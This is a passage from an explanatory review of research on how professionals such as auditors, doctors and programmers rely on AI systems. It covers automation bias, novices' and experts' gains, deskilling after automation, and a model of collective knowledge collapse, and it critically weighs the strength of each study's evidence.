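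A follow-up trial gives some idea of why the trained doctors went wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Some of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light that rated the advice on each case. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. A traffic light doesn't supply a diagnosis, so at least some of them must have been able to work out a better answer once they had a reason to look for one. That fits automation bias better than a lack of knowledge. The junior with the hotel loan, by contrast, might see a red light and still not know what was wrong.

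### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran larger experiments with an unaided comparison group. They gave people seven reasoning puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, some of the 359 participants worked alone. The others could consult a chatbot that randomly gave either the correct answer or the obvious wrong one, with a short rationale.

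People without the chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0 percent when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5 percent when it was set to give wrong ones. Those with access opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8 percent of the time.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and stop reasoning for themselves. They distinguish it from automation bias, which they take to mean particular errors rather than a general dependence. The experiments support this distinction only weakly, because they recorded people's answers and not their reasoning. The 79.8 percent figure probably overstates how often people gave up a better answer, because the chatbot made the mistakes that people tend to make unaided, and participants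 working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure of the harm.

The extended theory claims that novices overrate their own knowledge. Sutton and colleagues had to borrow this idea from studies of Internet search, but it also held for an interactive system in these experiments, though only on puzzles. Participants with the chatbot were 11.7 points more confident in their answers than those without it. About half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, and participants who had it were only about five points more accurate, averaged over right and wrong advice. In a later experiment, participants rated their confidence after each puzzle and were about equally confident whether the chatbot was set to be right or wrong.

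Shaw and Nave also paid people 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. The share of wrong chatbot answers that people rejected rose from 20.0 to 42.3 percent, so carelessness was part of the problem, but people still followed most of the wrong advice. The study did not specifically recruit professionals, and a puzzle is easier to check than a loan file, so the size of the effect may be different in an accounting firm.

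### Why novices can gain the most

Novices often benefit most from AI, even though they are so easily misled. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, had 185 second-year medical students rank possible diagnoses before and after consulting a chatbot. The rankings became more accurate for 65 students and less accurate for 26. The students who had done worst on their own improved most. However, they also had the most room to improve, and no comparison group took a second look at the case without AI, so the chatbot may not account for all of the improvement.

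The students who improved and those who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than the other students did. Hayden and colleagues conclude from this that the students did not seem able to tell helpful from harmful influence. That goes a little too far, because the students rated only how much the AI influenced them, and it had influenced both groups. The ratings don't show whether the students thought the influence was good.

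*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that less experienced doctors diagnosed rare blood diseases significantly better when they were given lists of possible diagnoses from language models, but specialists did not improve. The gains shrank markedly when a model's output was biased.

These findings and the fifth proposition can both be true, because they concern different averages. Let *u* be a person's accuracy without help, *r* their accuracy when the advice is right and *w* their accuracy when it is wrong. If the system is right in a share *p* of cases, the person's average accuracy with it is *pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*. The system helps on average when this is greater than *u*, which happens when

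*p* > (*u* − *w*) / (*r* − *w*)

The last column, calculated from Shaw and Nave's results, shows how often the chatbot would have to be right for people to break even.

| Participants | No AI (*u*) | Right advice (*r*) | Wrong advice (*w*) | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
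| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The people who did well on their own needed a much more accurate chatbot to benefit from it. Those with no reward or feedback would have gained from one that was wrong two times in three. These are rough estimates, because they assume that people would follow the advice just as often whatever the chatbot's accuracy. The unaided figures for the third experiment also come from a single puzzle per person, and its two groups differed in motivation and feedback rather than expertise. But the same arithmetic would apply to a junior and a partner. The junior has a low *u*, so a mediocre system can raise the junior's average while lowering the partner's.

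So the stronger version of the fifth proposition, that novices do worse with the system than alone, is not true in general. It can be true when the system's advice is wrong, and for any kind of work where the system is wrong often enough to fall below the break-even point, but a novice would have difficulty identifying that kind of work.

Averages also give every mistake the same weight. An auditor who gets nineteen small loans right but misses the failing hotel group scores 95 percent, despite having done a bad audit. Better models will raise *p*, and so the average, but they don't automatically raise *w*. If a long run of good advice makes people check less, *w* may fall, and the remaining errors, though rarer, will be harder to catch.

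### Whether experts gain from a match

The evidence for the sixth proposition is thinner. The insolvency and tax studies support it, but the law-enforcement officers in Jensen's lie-detection experiment gained no more than students did, and the blood specialists gained nothing. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors that was also disappointing. Doctors with access to a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those with only conventional resources, and the difference was not statistically significant.

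Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that recent results for the sixth proposition look more questionable, which they attribute to systems that don't let the expert and the software exchange views, as Arnold and Sutton's electronic colleague would. They may be partly right. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from a language model when they use it collaboratively or receive training in AI. Training can't be enough on its own, since Qazi's doctors had 20 hours of it. To test the explanation, researchers would have to rate how collaborative a system's design is before they see the results. If they decide that a system was not collaborative only after experts fail to benefit from it, no result could count against the proposition.

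The 2024 trial raises a different problem for the idea of a match. On the same cases, the language model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with conventional resources, so the doctors were arguably the less expert party. The fifth proposition would then apply to them, and relying on the system should put them at risk of poor decisions. But these doctors would have scored higher if they had relied on it more.

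Arnold and Sutton were writing about systems that held one expert's knowledge of one task, so they could sensibly ask whether a user was above or below that level. A language model may give a better answer than a specialist about one patient and make a beginner's mistake about the next. Qazi's doctors lost points by following wrong advice, while those in the 2024 trial lost them by not using good advice. Doctors in both trials needed to recognise whether the advice was right for the case in front of them, and neither years of practice nor a course in AI reliably enabled them to.

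## Skills that are lost and skills that are never learned

It takes skill to notice that a system's answer is wrong. In their seventh proposition, Arnold and Sutton predict that auditors who keep using a system will gradually lose that skill and the rest of their ability in the work the system covers. The prediction applies only to that work. An auditor whose software sets loan reserves may get worse at judging loans, but the theory doesn't predict that they will get worse at checking a client's inventory.

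Deskilling can happen when experts forget a skill they no longer use or when novices never learn it. To find out whether experts have lost a skill, researchers have to compare the same people's unaided work before and after a period of using the system. To find out whether novices have failed to learn one, researchers have to compare them with similar novices who trained without the system, because a novice can improve every year and still end up far less skilled than they would have been without it.

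### How the work stops teaching

Professionals learn much of what they know by doing the job, often without trying to learn. Sutton and colleagues describe expertise as a store of patterns, each with a suitable response attached. For example, an experienced auditor has learned from many files that a borrower with one large customer is fragile. The auditor recognises the same problem in a shipping company that leases all its vessels to a single client, even if the earlier borrowers were in other industries. Beginners tend to remember the surface details of a case instead, such as that the borrower ran hotels and the reserve was 30 percent, which don't help them with the shipping company.

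According to the extended theory, intelligent systems tend to keep novices at this stage. A junior busy filling in screens doesn't have to work out why a lost customer matters, so they don't learn the connection. Firms give juniors little incentive to learn more than the task requires, and those who believe they already understand loans have little reason to study them.

Dividing up the work makes this even harder. If software collects the payment records, another team values the collateral and the junior only fills in what is left, nobody sees how the whole judgement fits together. Sutton and colleagues ask how anyone can become an expert this way. They don't think software has to have this effect, and predict that novices would learn more from a system that showed them how the pieces connect.

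The explanation fits a distinction from research on learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) separates performance, how well people do a task while they have help, from learning, what they can still do later without it. People often learn more from practice that feels difficult, because they have to recall a rule or find their own mistake. A system that takes over those parts of the work can improve performance, which is normally all an employer sees, while reducing learning.

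### Evidence from accounting

McCall, Arnold and Sutton found this pattern in an experiment published in 2008. One group of management accountants learned with a computerised system that gave them easy access to information, while another searched printed materials. The group with the system did better on projects during the course. Several weeks later, when both groups took a test without materials, the group that had used the system remembered less and performed worse. The system was closer to a searchable library than an adviser, so the experiment mainly shows that easy access to information can reduce what people retain.

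In the same year, Dowling, Leech and Moroney studied audit seniors from several firms who had worked with their firms' software for several years. The seniors had identified a client's risks by hand in an experiment. Those whose firms used highly restrictive software did significantly worse than those whose firms used a less restrictive kind.

These auditors had used the software for much longer than people can in a laboratory, but they weren't randomly assigned to their firms. A firm that chooses restrictive software may also recruit different people or train them less. The comparison was also between two kinds of software, so it doesn't show how either group would have compared with auditors who had learned without any.

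Dowling and Leech's 2014 study of an audit firm is weaker evidence of deskilling. The new auditors thought they were better than their predecessors because they found the tasks so easy, while experienced colleagues doubted the newcomers could do the work without the system. Sutton and colleagues conclude that the new auditors overrated themselves. Sutton and colleagues may be right, but Dowling and Leech relied on what people at the firm told them, and older staff often think newcomers know too little.

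Sutton and colleagues also cite interviews by Stensjö in 2020, in which junior auditors admitted that they did not really understand what they were doing when they completed automated tasks. This supports the claim that the juniors weren't learning, but counts against the claim that juniors overrate themselves, because these juniors knew what they lacked and could still decide to ask for help.

### Programmers learning with AI

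*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tests the novice route more directly. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a little-known library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as they could.

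Half of the programmers could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write a complete, correct solution on request. Afterwards everyone took a quiz, without AI, on reading code, finding errors and understanding the ideas behind the library.

The programmers with AI scored 17 percent lower and were not significantly faster. According to the blog Engineer's Codex, the gap was about four points out of 27 and was largest on the questions about finding errors. That is worrying because programmers need this skill to check AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they had to fix the errors they ran into on their own. The assistant saved less time than one might expect because some people spent over 30 percent of the available time writing questions to it.

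More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although InfoQ (2026) described them as mostly junior. They were novices only in Trio. TTD ties expertise to the task, so experienced professionals are novices again whenever their work requires something new. The trial suggests that AI can interfere with their learning too.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six ways in which people used the assistant.

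| How participants used the assistant | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over more and more | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 31 min | 24% |

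The people with the highest scores also let the AI write their code, but then made sure they understood it. Only 26 people had the assistant, an average of about four for each pattern in the table, and, as Fan points out, they chose how to use it. Programmers who ask follow-up questions might learn more with any tool, and those who took 31 minutes may have been struggling from the start. Because Shen and Tamkin assigned access at random, the trial is good evidence that access to the assistant reduced learning, but much weaker evidence that using it differently would have prevented the loss.

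The quiz also came only minutes after the tasks, whereas a programmer who uses Trio every week for a year will have many more chances to learn it or to avoid learning it.

Fan's review of other trials, mostly with students, shows that AI doesn't always reduce learning. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48 percent better on the practice problems than those without AI, but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version of the tutor that gave hints rather than answers produced no detectable loss on the exam. Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with free use of a chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.

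Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in a study of 211 participants. Access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked for explanations gained the most, while those who had asked the assistant to write text for them lost their advantage once they no longer had the assistant.

The results are consistent with the idea that people learn when they do the thinking themselves. But Fan notes that researchers have randomised only who has AI or how it responds, not how much of the thinking people do. Fan therefore considers the explanation a strong candidate but not yet established, and adds that no study shows AI eroding skills across a whole population.

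### How experts lose practice

The theory attributes experts' loss of skill to lack of practice during a skill lay-off, which Sutton and colleagues expect to begin gradually. For example, a partner with too many files might let the system handle a simple loan, find nothing wrong with the result and do the same with the next one. Sutton and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Sauer and Chavaillaz in which even fairly short lay-offs could leave people less confident and less prepared to make decisions.

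The partner may not notice the change, because the system still produces good work, and their colleagues won't notice until the system fails or the firm removes it. This makes the expert route hard to study. Years can pass between the first use of a system and any visible loss, and few firms would want to tell researchers that their accountants can no longer do part of their job.

### The firm that withdrew its software

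Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, came across such a firm by chance while studying automation more generally. The firm, which they call AccComp, is an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. One of its departments keeps the books for other companies.

Part of that department's work is fixed asset management, which means accounting for things a company keeps for years, such as buildings, vehicles and machines. Accountants spread the loss in these assets' value, known as depreciation, over several years. In AccComp's country, company accounts and tax returns follow different rules, so accountants have to track two sets of figures and the difference between them. If nobody adjusts for that difference for several years, it can become very hard to trace. The law offers little practical guidance, so people learn this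 work mainly by doing it.

In 2008 AccComp adopted a specialised program, which Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call FAMSyst. The accountants entered the price of each asset and chose a depreciation method. FAMSyst calculated everything else and produced a report that looked like the official tax form. The vendor updated the program when the law changed, and its reports included answers to questions the tax office might ask. AccComp also made one accountant responsible for following the rules and teaching them to the others.

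FAMSyst worked extremely well: the errors that had often led to queries from the tax office largely disappeared, and the accountants had more time for other work. They also stopped thinking about how the program reached its figures, and rarely opened the function that explained them. Amy, one of the accountants, often stopped listening during internal training because the software already handled the rules. The accountants sent the program's reports to the tax office without examining them, although they were legally responsible for their contents.

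In 2015 the managers replaced FAMSyst and the main accounting system with a single new system to simplify the firm's software. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to doing that work in Excel. The accountant who had trained the others was unhappy with the decision and left soon afterwards. When the department head asked where some numbers in a tax report came from, an accountant said they came from the FAMSyst report.

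Some months later, the tax office and several clients began asking why the balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the two sets of depreciation figures. FAMSyst had always done this automatically, and Amy recalled that the accountants "kind of didn't even know" about it. AccComp had to bring in consultants from FAMSyst's vendor to trace the differences and correct the reports.

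The accountants asked for similar functions in the new system, but the managers thought accountants should be able to do this work themselves. So the accountants relearned it. They used old client files to work out how FAMSyst had calculated its figures, and studied the manual and the tax rules. The firm held workshops, made outside training compulsory and told staff to write down what they learned. By mid-2017, two years after the change, their skills were clearly improving. AccComp then tried to automate some of the repetitive steps again, but kept the accountants responsible for understanding them.

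### Why the loss went unnoticed

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case with four feedback loops, all of which start from the burden of managing fixed assets by hand. In the first two, people act to reduce that burden. The other two increase the firm's dependence on the software.

- Mindfulness: accountants pay close attention to the work and become better at it, so it gradually becomes easier.
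- Reliance: accountants let the software do the work, which makes it easier immediately.
- Individual skill erosion: the more accountants rely on the software, the more complacent they become. They pay less attention and lose skill, so the work would be harder to do without the software, and they rely on it even more.
- Organisational skill erosion: the software improves the firm's results, so managers also become complacent and stop enforcing training. The accountants then pay even less attention.

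Peter Senge, in his work on management, calls the underlying pattern "shifting the burden". An everyday example is someone who drinks coffee because they are tired. The coffee helps at once, so they put off the better but slower solution of sleeping more, and come to need more coffee. Coffee isn't harmful in itself, and neither was FAMSyst. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that a firm can benefit from such software if its staff keep paying attention to the work.

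The model explains why reliable software can erode skill more than unreliable software. If FAMSyst had made a mistake every month, the accountants would have had to keep checking it and would have remembered how to do the work.

In the extended theory, Sutton and colleagues predict that experts are less likely to lose their skills if a system shows how it reaches its conclusions. This case fits that prediction poorly, because FAMSyst did show its reasoning but the accountants hardly ever looked at it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think the explanations may even have encouraged reliance, because people felt reassured that they could look something up if they needed to. The law-enforcement officers in Jensen's lie-detection experiment often left the explanations unopened too, so showing a system's reasoning can protect a skill only if people have a reason to look at it.

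The case has limits. Only four of the interviewees had experienced the loss themselves, and they described it from memory. Nobody had tested their skills before FAMSyst arrived. Amy and another accountant, Mary, had joined the department around the time AccComp introduced the program and never knew the work as well as their more experienced colleague Sue. They had therefore never fully learned some of the skills they seemed to have lost. Sutton and colleagues, who cite earlier reports of what appears to be the same case, present it as experts falling to the level of advanced novices, which fits Sue better than Amy or Mary.

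### Colonoscopy without the AI

Medicine, unlike the accounting case, has a measure of performance from before and after automation was introduced. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates have a lower risk of cancer later. Computer-aided detection is AI that marks suspicious areas on the video as the doctor works.

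*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. They looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

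Budzyń's team used existing records, and nobody had assigned patients or periods at random, so the decline could have other explanations. The season or a change in the kinds of patients who came in could have made a difference. For example, if doctors had begun to use AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer to find. The team adjusted for some differences and still found a decline, but a comparison of two three-month periods can't rule out all of these explanations. The review found no other direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI.

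In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in a trial that ran from November 2021 to June 2025. The doctors worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues expected the doctors to find more polyps with AI and to keep that improvement after it was removed. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres, which tends to rise and fall with the adenoma detection rate.

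| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but their results afterwards were almost the same as before, once Pedersen's team accounted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results barely changed at any stage. The team found neither deskilling nor lasting improvement in either group.

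This makes the Polish result look less like a general rule, but doesn't refute it. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian data are compatible with anything from a 24 percent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 percent rise. The Polish estimate, a 31 percent fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, lies outside that range, but the two teams measured slightly different things. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from using the AI. If they mostly ignored its marks, they kept practising their own skill, and the theory wouldn't predict any loss.

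The trial provides weaker evidence about the doctors who were still learning. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final stage. That stage also took place, on average, almost two years after their first colonoscopy in the study, so they might have improved through ordinary practice. The trial had no comparison group of similar doctors who had trained without AI, so it can't show whether AI hindered their learning.

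In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared doctors trained with AI to doctors trained conventionally. They report that training with AI improved the quality of the doctors' later colonoscopies. But the study included only six doctors, so one unusually good trainee could have made much of the difference.

### When people keep what they gained

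The best-known evidence that workers can learn from AI comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied agents who used software that suggested replies to customers. The software helped agents resolve 15 percent more problems on average. When outages cut off the suggestions, the agents kept some of their gains, which suggests they had learned from the replies they had seen.

This is the opposite of what happened at AccComp, and the difference in the work may explain why. Many times a day, a support agent reads a suggestion, decides whether to use it and soon finds out how the customer reacts. The accountants received a finished report and heard nothing more unless something was wrong. If this explanation is correct, Arnold and Sutton's seventh proposition is too broad, because continued use can also build skill when the system leaves people a decision to make and they can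 see the result.

Gains don't always last, though. Wiles and colleagues, cited by Shen and Tamkin, studied consultants without a technical background who used AI for data science. The consultants could do much more with the AI, but lost the extra ability when they no longer had it. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an exoskeleton, which makes people stronger only while they wear it. The consultants had little knowledge of data science to connect the AI's answers to, whereas the AI helped the support agents with a job they already did every day.

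### The Google effect and the brain

The extended theory also relies on a broader claim about memory. In a good team, nobody has to remember everything. One auditor knows about hotels, another knows tax law, and each remembers what to ask the other. Psychologists call this a transactive memory system. It works because everyone contributes some knowledge. Sutton and colleagues argue that people who depend on the Internet or an intelligent system stop contributing knowledge and remember only where to find answers.

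Their main source is a 2011 paper in *Science*, in which Sparrow, Liu and Wegner reported that people remember information less well when they expect a computer to store it. This became known as the "Google effect". In 2018 a large replication project led by Colin Camerer repeated one of the paper's experiments, which tested whether difficult trivia questions make people think of computers, and could not reproduce the result. This is a reason to be more cautious about the paper, but it doesn't directly refute the memory experiments, which matter most to TTD and which the project did not repeat.

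Sutton and colleagues also use the paper to support the much stronger claim that people are losing the ability to store information in long-term memory, that the part of the brain responsible for memory is shrinking, and that the part used for finding information is becoming more active. Sparrow's team tested people's memory and measured their reaction times. They did not scan anyone's brain, so their paper can't support a claim about the size of any part of it.

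Sutton and colleagues cite a 2015 article by Loh and Kanai for similar claims about young professionals who grew up with the Internet. Evidence that heavy Internet users have different brains would not be enough here either, because people with certain brains might use the Internet more. To show that Internet use shrinks part of the brain, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and separate the effect of the Internet from other changes in their lives.

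The seventh proposition doesn't depend on any of this. McCall's accountants remembered less after using an information system, whatever was happening in their brains. AccComp is also a fairly clear example of one-sided transactive memory. Its staff knew they could get the answers from FAMSyst and from the colleague who ran the training, but they lost access to both within a short time.

### When losing a skill does no harm

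Evidence of deskilling is not by itself evidence of harm. People have always given up skills when they found better tools. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues mention handwriting, which many people have replaced with typing, and changing gears by hand, which drivers of automatic cars don't need to do. Keeping up an obsolete skill also takes time that could go into learning something more useful.

AccComp's experience could support this view. For seven years, FAMSyst produced better reports than the accountants had by hand, and the clients were better off. If the firm had kept the program, the loss of skill might never have caused a visible problem. One could reasonably conclude that the managers' real mistake was removing the software before they understood what it did.

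The accountants were still legally responsible for reports they could no longer check. AccComp had also become dependent on the vendor, which could have raised its price or discontinued the product. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues consider skill erosion harmful when people remain accountable for work they don't understand well enough to handle a failure.

Doing a task and checking it are different skills. Someone who can't do long division may still notice that a calculator's answer is ten times too large, and for most purposes that is enough. Shen and Tamkin made a similar distinction in their quiz, which tested whether people could read code and find faults in it. They left out questions that required writing code because programmers can easily correct small syntax errors with AI or a web search. AccComp's accountants probably didn't need to be able to calculate every depreciation difference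 by hand, but they did need to know that someone had to record the differences.

People often learn to check a task by first learning to do it. The programmers who fixed their own errors did better on the quiz, even though they didn't have to write anything for it. A firm that wants to keep only the skill of checking may need another way to teach it.

A lost skill also matters more if people sometimes still have to work without the system. In the Polish study, the fall in adenoma detection occurred among real patients whom doctors examined without AI. If deskilling caused that fall, those patients were worse off, however well the AI worked for others.

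### From expert back to novice

In 2018 Sutton, Arnold and Holt argued that deskilling and reliance reinforce each other. Experts who rely on a system lose their skills and become like novices, who have to rely on it.

At first, the partner with the hotel loan had their own estimate of 20 percent, which gave them a reason to question the system's 30. Suppose the partner then leaves most loans to the system for five years. When a similar file arrives, they no longer have an estimate of their own, and 30 percent looks reasonable. They accept it, so they get no practice on this loan either. If the system's figure is wrong, they are now less likely to notice.

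AccComp's accountants went through part of this process. Once they had lost their skills, they asked the managers to bring the automation back. The managers interrupted the loop by refusing and making them relearn the work. Relearning took about two years, and the firm needed outside help to correct its reports in the meantime. No study has yet followed the same experts from their first use of a system to the point where they can't work without it, so it is unclear how often the whole loop occurs. The experienced doctors in Norway showed no sign of entering it.

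A firm that discovers the problem too late could hire an expert from somewhere else, provided that other firms are still training them.

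## How a profession's knowledge and training could run down

A profession, unlike a single firm, has to produce its own experts. In their eighth proposition, Arnold and Sutton predict that the more widely and the longer a profession uses intelligent systems, the less its knowledge will grow.

Suppose one audit partner judges hotel loans by the hotels' bookings, and another by how quickly the hotels pay their suppliers. The two argue over a case and realise that late payments show up months before bookings fall. Colleagues copy the idea, and it eventually reaches the textbooks. If both partners had learned the job from the same system, they would probably have used the same method and had nothing to argue about. If they had left loans to the system for years, they might both have missed the late payments.

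The proposition therefore assumes that new knowledge comes from experts who think differently and exchange ideas, that shared systems make them think alike, and that people who have lost skill have less to contribute.

### Testing the assumptions

Disagreement among experts is a plausible source of new knowledge, but not the only one. Sutton and colleagues mention that AI systems in medicine already search research findings for patterns and suggest new treatments. If a field's tools made discoveries, its knowledge could grow even if its experts disagreed less. They answer that nearly all the systems in the professions automate existing work and add nothing to what the field knows. This claim comes from a book that Richard and Daniel Susskind published in 2015, so the answer is weaker now than it was then.

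Some evidence that shared systems reduce variety comes from writing. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Kosmyna and colleagues in which people who wrote with ChatGPT produced much more similar texts. Similar essays don't prove that experts would come to share the same methods. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, models AI systems that pool what people believe. In the model, replacing several specialised systems with one global system made people's long-run beliefs less accurate on at least one subject.

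This suggests that the number of different systems matters, as well as how much people rely on them. In the 1980s Peat Marwick had CFILE and Coopers & Lybrand had ExperTAX, so auditors who deferred completely to their software could still have disagreed with auditors at another firm. If firms now build their tools on the same language model, the profession loses some of that variety.

Public websites give some idea of whether people contribute less. Programmers used to post their problems on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site where others could find the solutions for years afterwards. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) cites a documented 25 percent fall in this kind of sharing. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar consider the evidence strong that programmers were getting the same help from AI instead, and describe a similar pattern on Wikipedia in areas where ChatGPT is a good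 substitute.

These programmers had stopped asking questions in public and had not necessarily lost any skill, so a field's shared knowledge can suffer before its members get worse at their jobs. But the site had probably already answered some of the missing questions, and losing those would do little harm.

Knowledge can also survive outside the profession, as it did at the software vendor whose consultants corrected AccComp's reports. But a profession in AccComp's position would depend on its suppliers for new ideas as well.

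Sutton and colleagues consider the eighth proposition even harder to test than the seventh, because it is unclear how to tell whether a field has stagnated. Researchers could count new audit methods, but a change in the law can produce dozens of them without anyone understanding loans any better. Researchers also have no auditing profession that works without software to use as a comparison.

### A model of knowledge collapse

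Direct evidence is scarce, so Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar used a mathematical model to work out when a field's knowledge would run down. They divide what people need to know into two parts. General knowledge is useful to everyone in the field, such as why hotel businesses fail. Context-specific knowledge concerns a single case, such as which of this group's subsidiaries have guaranteed its debts.

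People usually learn about a particular case and the general subject together. An auditor who studies one hotel's file also learns something about hotels, which can help other auditors. But the auditor is rewarded for getting this file right. The contribution to everyone else's knowledge is tiny and brings the auditor almost nothing, so it doesn't affect how hard they study.

The basic model adds several strong assumptions:

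- Knowledge of a case is worthless without general knowledge.
- AI gives advice about the case but adds nothing to general knowledge.
- General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.
- Each generation lasts for one period, and everyone in it is alike.

Let *K* be the accuracy of the field's general knowledge, *L* what its members add to it by learning during one period, and *d* the amount of change in the world. In simpler letters than the original, the central equation is:

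1/*K*(next) = 1/(*K* + *L*) + *d*

The term 1/*K* is the field's remaining uncertainty. Learning reduces it, and change in the world increases it again.

Suppose *K* is 4 and *d* is 0.05. If members add 1 in every period, learning exactly offsets change, and *K* stays at 4. If good AI advice leads them to learn half as much, *K* drops to about 3.7 after one period and eventually settles at about 2.9, so the field's knowledge declines but doesn't collapse.

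It collapses only if people keep reducing their effort as general knowledge declines. They have a reason to, because the details of a hotel's guarantees are less useful to someone who doesn't understand hotels. As *K* falls, people gain less from studying a case, so they study less and *K* falls further.

Whether this process stops depends on how strongly people respond to the lower reward. The threshold in the model is an elasticity of 4, at which a 1 percent fall in the reward for learning reduces effort by about 4 percent. If people respond less strongly than this, more accurate AI leaves the field with less general knowledge, but some always remains. If they respond more strongly, a field that starts with knowledge above a tipping point can keep most of it, while one that starts below eventually loses it all. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy the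 field eventually loses all its general knowledge, however much it had at the start.

People can be worse off even without a collapse. As AI becomes more accurate, the benefit of better advice at first outweighs the loss of general knowledge, but later the loss outweighs the benefit. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls the accuracy at which people are best off a "sweet spot".

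In this model, the field's knowledge declines even though everyone gives the AI's advice exactly the weight it deserves, with no automation bias or complacency. Arnold and Sutton's theory might lead a firm to teach its staff when to trust a system, but people in this model already know that, so the training would not prevent the decline.

### How likely a collapse is

An elasticity above 4 would be a very strong response. At an elasticity of 5, a 10 percent fall in the reward for learning would reduce effort by about 41 percent. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* notes that the elasticity is crucial to the model but has not been measured.

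The figure may be lower in the professions. Doctors, for example, have to complete years of training however good the software is, and Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar cite medicine as a field where institutions make effort less elastic. According to the Stone Center summary, where training is mandatory, AI will erode shared knowledge but not eliminate it. The same probably applies to auditors, who also have to qualify. But auditors pick up much of their judgement on the job, and a compulsory course covers only what its designers already know to include.

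The critique also objects to the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar themselves mention AI's role in designing new proteins. In an extension of the model, they let AI generate some general knowledge, and the field's knowledge then falls to a low level instead of to zero. This result holds as long as AI-generated data is not a perfect substitute for human learning, which seems less likely to remain true as the systems improve.

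The Stone Center summary describes the proposed remedy as a temporary ban on AI that gives personalised advice, followed by a permanent limit on its accuracy. The critique calls this politically infeasible. A doctor would have to give today's patient worse advice so that other doctors kept learning, and few patients would agree to that. Sharing what people learn more widely would not require worse advice, and it always improves welfare in the model. The critique recommends much the same thing.

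Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations and that everyone in it has the same preferences. She argues that including an older generation would change the main results about when knowledge is stable. In an audit firm, a 60-year-old partner works beside a 23-year-old trainee and can pass on knowledge that isn't written down. That could slow the decline considerably, but only if the firm is willing to pay for both people's time.

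### Why a firm may automate too much

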